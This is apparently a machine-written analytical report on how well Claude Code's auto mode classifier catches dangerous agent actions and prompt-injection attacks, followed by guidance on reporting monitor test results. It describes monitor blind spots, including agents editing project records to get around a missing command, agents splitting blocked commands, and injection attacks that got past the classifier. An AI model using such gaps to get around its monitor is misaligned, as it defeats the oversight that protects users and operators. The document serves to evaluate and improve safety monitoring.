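The benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those records directly, and the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project. Excluding these edits lowers the miss rate by about 11 points, compared with a total gap of 64. Even if the remaining 91 actions carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the interval for their miss rate would start at about 50%, well above 30%.

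A skipped edit may do no harm if a developer reviews it before it takes effect. But Ji and colleagues point out that some projects use files to control live infrastructure, where an edit can have the same effect as a command.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so the right answer often depended on details that the classifier couldn't see, such as who owned a job. They warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of work. Anthropic had also warned at launch that the classifier might let risky actions through when the context is ambiguous, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

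The 81% miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks within the benchmark. Removing stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 dangerous actions, and auto mode missed 78 of those 84. Without that task, the miss rate falls to 64% (37 of 58).

A language model judged whether each action was dangerous, and a human who checked 50 of its judgements disagreed with six. At that rate, about 30 of the 253 judgements would be wrong. Even if all 30 errors had counted harmless actions as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

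False alarms were also far more common than in the March test. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it checked (31.9%), compared with 29.7% of the dangerous ones, so its verdicts did not separate dangerous actions from harmless ones in these cases. The agent sometimes retried a blocked command in smaller pieces, which inflated the number of false alarms, but a stricter classifier would still have blocked more legitimate work too.

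Ji and colleagues also ran the same prompts with no monitor. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. They ran each prompt only once per setting, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

### Comparison with human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with the manual approval it would replace. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared on screen in place of one ordinary permission request. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

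| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Chance can't explain a split of 800 to 6. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same, which supports Anthropic's argument that people tire of approving commands and stop reading them.

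The 89% is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If all 1,053 were different and independent, the 95% interval would be about 87% to 91%. If the testers saw only 20 different commands and auto mode blocked 18 of them every time, the interval would be 68% to 99%, and even 68% would be far better than the testers managed.

The testers may also have been less careful than developers usually are because they weren't working on their own code, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The study doesn't measure auto mode's false alarm rate. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

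Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that used either manual approval or auto mode. All of them had been flagged by its safety pipeline and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity tested.

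These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the pipeline flags in each mode. Suppose the two modes have the same number of sessions, and 30 sessions in each involve serious harm. If the pipeline flags 476 manual sessions and 1,250 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the pipeline also flags sessions in which auto mode stopped something dangerous.

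Users also choose their own mode. Cautious users may keep manual approval for production systems, as Anthropic recommends, where an agent can do the most damage, so the comparison could overstate auto mode's advantage. It could also understate that advantage, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to cause harm. To separate these effects, Anthropic would need to assign modes to similar sessions at random, or at least compare harm across all sessions doing similar work.

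### Hardening against Apollo's attacks

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that got past auto mode and recommended ways to stop them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

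That pool includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the repairs, so the fall may overstate the improvement on new attacks. A separate set that Anthropic never saw provides better evidence. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic reasonably takes this as a sign that the repairs also work on new attacks.

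How strong a sign this is depends on the size of the held-out set, which Anthropic doesn't give. If it contained 100 attacks and the old version missed 12, the new version would catch about six of those 12 and miss about two that the old version caught. If the repairs had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur 29% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, the split would be about 60 to 18, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

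If the old version had missed fewer than about 4% of the held-out attacks, the newly missed attacks would have outnumbered the newly caught ones, so the overall miss rate would have risen.

Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot mainly as a way to develop methods for testing monitors. The paper raises questions that a monitor's developers have to settle, including what counts as a user's permission and whether the monitor should step in when the agent makes a risky change or only when it runs or publishes that change. Testers who answer these questions differently would label some actions differently, and so report different miss rates for the same monitor.

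### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios for Anthropic, running each one ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode. No attack succeeded. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on a model's attack success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 attempts on it were independent, but it is 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios are.

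Either way, the bound describes the model and the monitor together. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even with a monitor that did nothing, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would then have been 52% in 720 attempts and 14% in all 2,160. The test therefore provides very little evidence about what auto mode added.

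The same evaluation is much more informative about the monitor in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 137 times out of 720 with full access and 42 times with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on, a reduction of 69%. The final attack success rate was higher with the reviewer than with auto mode, but the reviewer had far more attacks to stop. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer, which could change the result.

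Some evidence suggests that auto mode stops attacks of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on, which suggests that at least one succeeded without it. A tester could measure the monitor's own miss rate by pairing it with an agent that falls for the attacks more often, or by giving it recorded actions from an agent that already fell for them.

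Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so all the tested models faced unfamiliar attacks. An attacker who targeted the newer models directly might do better. Later in August, the security researcher Rehberger reported an attack from outside the 72 scenarios that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Rehberger cautioned that the samples were small. His result is compatible with the earlier perfect record, because some attacks can succeed most of the time even when the average success rate is very low.

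The software has also changed since then. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205, while Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode from version 2.1.283. The perfect record may not hold for the newer version.

### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the scripts it calls. A classifier that judges the command from its text may be unable to tell which will happen. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but ran harmless code.

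Under auto mode's rules, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, as did 14.8% of a broader set of 682 coding tasks. Without any approval step, the rates were 71.6% and 19.7%, but those runs used different software to operate the agent, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference. These are rates of harm across tasks, not miss rates. Auto mode also wrongly blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins.

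The classifier in these runs was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model. The percentages therefore don't apply to the monitor Anthropic runs, though both classifiers lack the same information.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the built-in check with their own system, Caper, and kept the same agent and classifier model. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what it changes, and shows the classifier a short report before deciding whether to keep the result. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the 102 tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682. However, a command might behave differently the next time it runs, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to Caper.

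Anthropic has made a smaller change in the same direction. By August, when the agent was about to run a command that might discard unsaved changes, the classifier had information on whether the project contained any.

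## How to report validation results when the evidence is limited

Some published results for auto mode are hard to interpret because a single number is missing, such as how many different commands the paid testers saw or how many attacks Apollo's held-out test contained. Anthropic could have supplied both numbers without further testing.

### What the report should contain

A reader who wants to check a claim about a monitor needs the following:

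- Raw counts for dangerous and harmless cases separately, at the threshold the operator will use. A miss rate of 4% could be one miss in 25 or 40 in 1,000, and the upper bounds are about 18% and 5%.
- An interval, with its method and confidence level. The same results can give quite different upper limits, depending on the method and whether the interval is one-sided.
- The number of distinct scenarios and templates, as well as runs. Repeats and near-copies add little evidence about other attacks.
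- Where the scenarios came from and how the tester chose them. An interval applies only to the source that the scenarios fairly represent.
- What the developer tuned on the scenarios, and how many versions they tried. A monitor chosen for its score on a suite will usually do worse on new scenarios.
- Who checked the labels, and how often they agreed. If a reviewer decides that an action the monitor let pass was dangerous after all, 12 catches out of 12 become 12 out of 13, and the upper bound rises from 22% to 32%.
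- Results for each domain and kind of danger. A respectable average can include a domain where the monitor misses more than half the attacks.
- Each miss, with the harm it could have caused. One miss that deletes a production database may matter more than ten that expose test files.
- How many runs ended without a verdict, and what the system did next. If it let a dangerous action through because the monitor timed out, that is a miss.
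- Versions of the monitor, its instructions and the agent. Changing any of them can change the results.
- The dangers, domains and conditions that the tester left out. Otherwise readers may assume that a general claim covers them.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends a similar list for benchmarks of AI systems that do research. That list also includes the intended claim and the unit over which the evaluator averages. The unit can change the main reported figure a good deal. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 attacks in one domain and 5 of 10 in another, its catch rate is 86% averaged over scenarios and 70% averaged over domains.

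*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an agent benchmark result is incomplete without figures for agreement between raters, among other things. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each label five of 100 cases dangerous but choose entirely different ones. They agree on 90 of the 100 cases, all of them harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

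kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here chance alone would give 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero, which means the reviewers agreed no more often than if they had labelled at random.

Ferrando's small study of two monitors follows much of the list. The labels came from the design of the scenarios, and Ferrando checked them against a record of which actions took effect, so they didn't depend on either monitor's verdict. The paper reports that neither monitor failed or timed out while both were running. It also lists the software versions, which differed between the safety and speed tests, and reports the two sets of results separately.

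Published results for language models often lack such details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. These results are for models rather than monitors, but a monitor built on a language model depends on the same settings.

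### Rewriting a claim of 100%

Suppose a developer advertises a monitor that "detects 100% of unsafe actions". The evidence is a test in which it flagged 12 of 12 dangerous actions, all by coding agents. The 100% is correct for those actions. For others from the same source, the upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22.1%

To rewrite the claim, the developer has to add the facts that the advertisement left out. In this invented case, most of them are favourable:

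> Version 1.3 of the monitor flagged all 12 dangerous file deletions in a random sample from our log of coding-agent incidents. The upper bound on its miss rate for such incidents is about 22% at 95% confidence (exact binomial method, one-sided), assuming the 12 are independent. We ran each incident once, with version 2.0 of the agent. We had not used any of the incidents to build, tune or choose the monitor. Two reviewers labelled the incidents separately and agreed on all 12. We tested no harmless actions, so we do not know the false alarm rate. We also did not test other kinds of danger or agents outside coding.

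Readers will often see only a headline, so the developer also needs a short version that isn't misleading on its own, such as "The monitor caught all 12 logged file deletions we tested, but it could still miss up to 22% of similar ones. We did not test for false alarms."

Less favourable facts would require a weaker claim. If the 12 deletions were three variations on each of four incidents, the bound would rise from 22% to 53%. If the developer had written the scenarios by hand, they wouldn't be a random sample, and the report would have to omit the 22% bound. If the developer had tuned the monitor on these incidents, the test would show only that it now catches them.

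Even the favourable version covers only incidents that somebody noticed and logged. The lack of harmless cases is also a serious gap, because a monitor that flags every action would score 12 out of 12 too. This is usually the easiest gap to fill, since ordinary sessions contain plenty of harmless actions.

### What each kind of evidence allows a developer to say

| Evidence | Permitted wording | Wording to avoid |
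|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: a few chosen scenarios | "The monitor blocked these 12 actions." | "The monitor blocks 100% of unsafe actions." |
| Estimate for one source: a fair, held-out sample from a source that the report describes | "For incidents like those in this log, the upper bound on the miss rate is 22% at 95% confidence." | "The monitor misses at most 22% of attacks." |
| Estimate across domains: enough scenarios in each of many domains, chosen at random and not used to build the monitor | "The monitor passed in all 29 domains. At 95% confidence, it would fail the same test in at most 10% of domains like these." | "The monitor works in any domain." |
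| Effect in live use: similar sessions with and without the monitor, assigned at random | "In this system, from June to August, sessions with the monitor had half as many harmful outcomes." | "The monitor halves the harm from AI agents." |

More scenarios from the same log would lower the 22%, but no number of them would support a claim about domains or live use. A developer with results from only three domains can still make a useful claim by naming each domain and giving its estimate. The different miss rates for auto mode are mostly estimates for particular sources, so "misses 17%" and "misses 81%" can both be accurate if the writer states what each figure is a percentage of.

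The claim about live use can require a lot of data because serious harm is rare. Suppose two in every 1,000 sessions end in harm without the monitor, and one in 1,000 with it. An operator would need about 18,500 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided).

### Whether a very small suite should yield a percentage

Researchers report results from small test suites in different ways. Zhang, who tested the agent runtime with 33 scripted tasks, gives counts and declines to estimate risk in real use. Ferrando does much the same, stating in the main table's caption that the counts apply only to the constructed requirements and inputs. Bowyer and colleagues, by contrast, assume that evaluations of language models should include error bars, and their simulations include tests of only three items.

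The best reason to give only a list of outcomes is that an upper bound on the miss rate applies only to the collection the test requests were drawn from. Ferrando's six unsafe requests weren't drawn from a larger collection, so the 39% upper bound doesn't apply to any set of requests. People also tend to repeat a percentage without its conditions, whereas a list of six specific requests is hard to mistake for a general miss rate.

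The best reason to calculate an interval, rather than only list the results, is that readers will work out a percentage anyway. Most will take "12 of 12" as 100%, and few will guess that a monitor that misses one action in five has a 7% chance of catching all 12. Testers can't always avoid small suites. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. When labels are that expensive, people will make decisions based on small samples, and they can't judge from a bare list how much luck could have affected the result.

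Part of the disagreement comes from using one percentage for two quantities. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends that evaluators state whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark itself or accuracy across similar items. A result of "12 of 12" fully describes accuracy on the benchmark, apart from variation between runs. Reporting accuracy across similar items requires the interval, which makes sense only if the tester can say what those items are.

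A tester with twenty or fewer scenarios should always list the outcomes, since the list takes up less than a page. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the tester should put the interval next to the list. If they were picked by hand, the tester can still write that even a random sample of 12 with no misses would leave miss rates of up to 22% plausible. This shows readers how small the test was without presenting 22% as a measurement of the monitor's miss rate.

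### What current guidance asks for

Most current guidance is about testing language models, and much of it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, and invited comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

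*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton researchers, quotes parts of the draft's reporting section. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and includes a practice on reporting qualified claims. The researchers want the draft to also recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

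NIST's statistical report AI 800-3, published in February, recommends that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. In the rewritten claim above, "assuming that the 12 are independent" discloses one such assumption.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, acknowledge what they have excluded, and compare automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises them to record each change they make to the test between runs, the reason for it and its effect. All of this advice would suit a monitor's test report, although the document excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, and leaves the special problems of testing agents to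 other guides.

The Network also points to a stricter rule in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions, which a small suite from one domain can't establish by itself.

Something called a "requirement" can be optional. NIST explains that the requirements in its draft on AI documentation apply only to people who choose to adopt the document and want to claim that they conform to it.

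### How to spend a limited budget for further tests

Suppose the developer in the worked example can do 150 more dangerous runs. The agents will work in three domains, and the developer expects 60% of real attacks to occur in coding, 30% in email and 10% in web browsing. The table shows four ways to allocate the runs. The bounds come from Bishop and Povyakalo's method, which finds the worst miss rates consistent with the test results. They include the original 12 scenarios, and assume that the monitor catches everything in the tests and that the scenarios fairly represent each domain.

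| Next 150 runs | Upper bound if the expected shares are right | Upper bound if all attacks move to the least-tested domain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the 12 old scenarios | 53% | 100% |
| 150 new coding scenarios | 41% | 100% |
| 85 coding, 49 email, 16 browsing | 1.8% | 17% |
| 42 coding, 54 email, 54 browsing | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Repeating the old scenarios does not change the bound. New coding scenarios lower it only a little, because 40% of the expected attacks are in domains with no tests. Dividing the runs among domains in proportion to their expected shares of attacks gives the lowest bound if those shares are right, but giving each domain the same total is safer if attackers can choose which domain to attack.

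The same reasoning applies to kinds of danger within a domain. A developer can start with a few scenarios of each untested kind, because serious weaknesses show up quickly. If a monitor misses half the attacks of some kind, five independent scenarios have a 97% chance of revealing at least one miss. Testing twenty kinds this way would take 100 scenarios. Five scenarios without a miss don't show that the miss rate is low, since its upper bound is still 45%. The developer should therefore add more scenarios for the kinds that are most common or could do the most damage.

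The Princeton researchers make a good case for some repeats. They ran each task five times in their own tests of agents and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. A single run of each scenario can't distinguish a monitor that always misses the same 10% of attacks from one that misses each attack 10% of the time. The developer of the first monitor can look for what the missed attacks have in common. With the second, an attacker who tries any attack ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once.

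A reasonable compromise is to run every new scenario once, then repeat all the misses and a random sample of the catches. Repeating only the misses would leave out attacks that the monitor happened to catch the first time. If attackers can easily retry, a larger share of the test runs should be repeats.

Before the first run, the developer should write down the number of scenarios, where they will come from, how many misses are acceptable, and what counts as an invalid scenario. Reuel and colleagues include such advance registration in their reporting framework. It matters because a tester who has seen a miss can usually find a reason to call the scenario unrealistic. A monitor that misses 5% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching every attack in a 59-scenario test. If the tester may discard one miss afterwards, the chance that the monitor appears to catch every attack rises to 20%.

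The plan should also reserve some of the budget, because a repaired monitor must be tested on fresh scenarios, and it should state what the operator will do after each possible result. With 54 email scenarios, the upper bound on the miss rate is 5.4% after no misses, 8.5% after one and 11.2% after two. An operator who decided in advance to accept a bound of up to 10% would use the monitor for email after one miss, but not after two.
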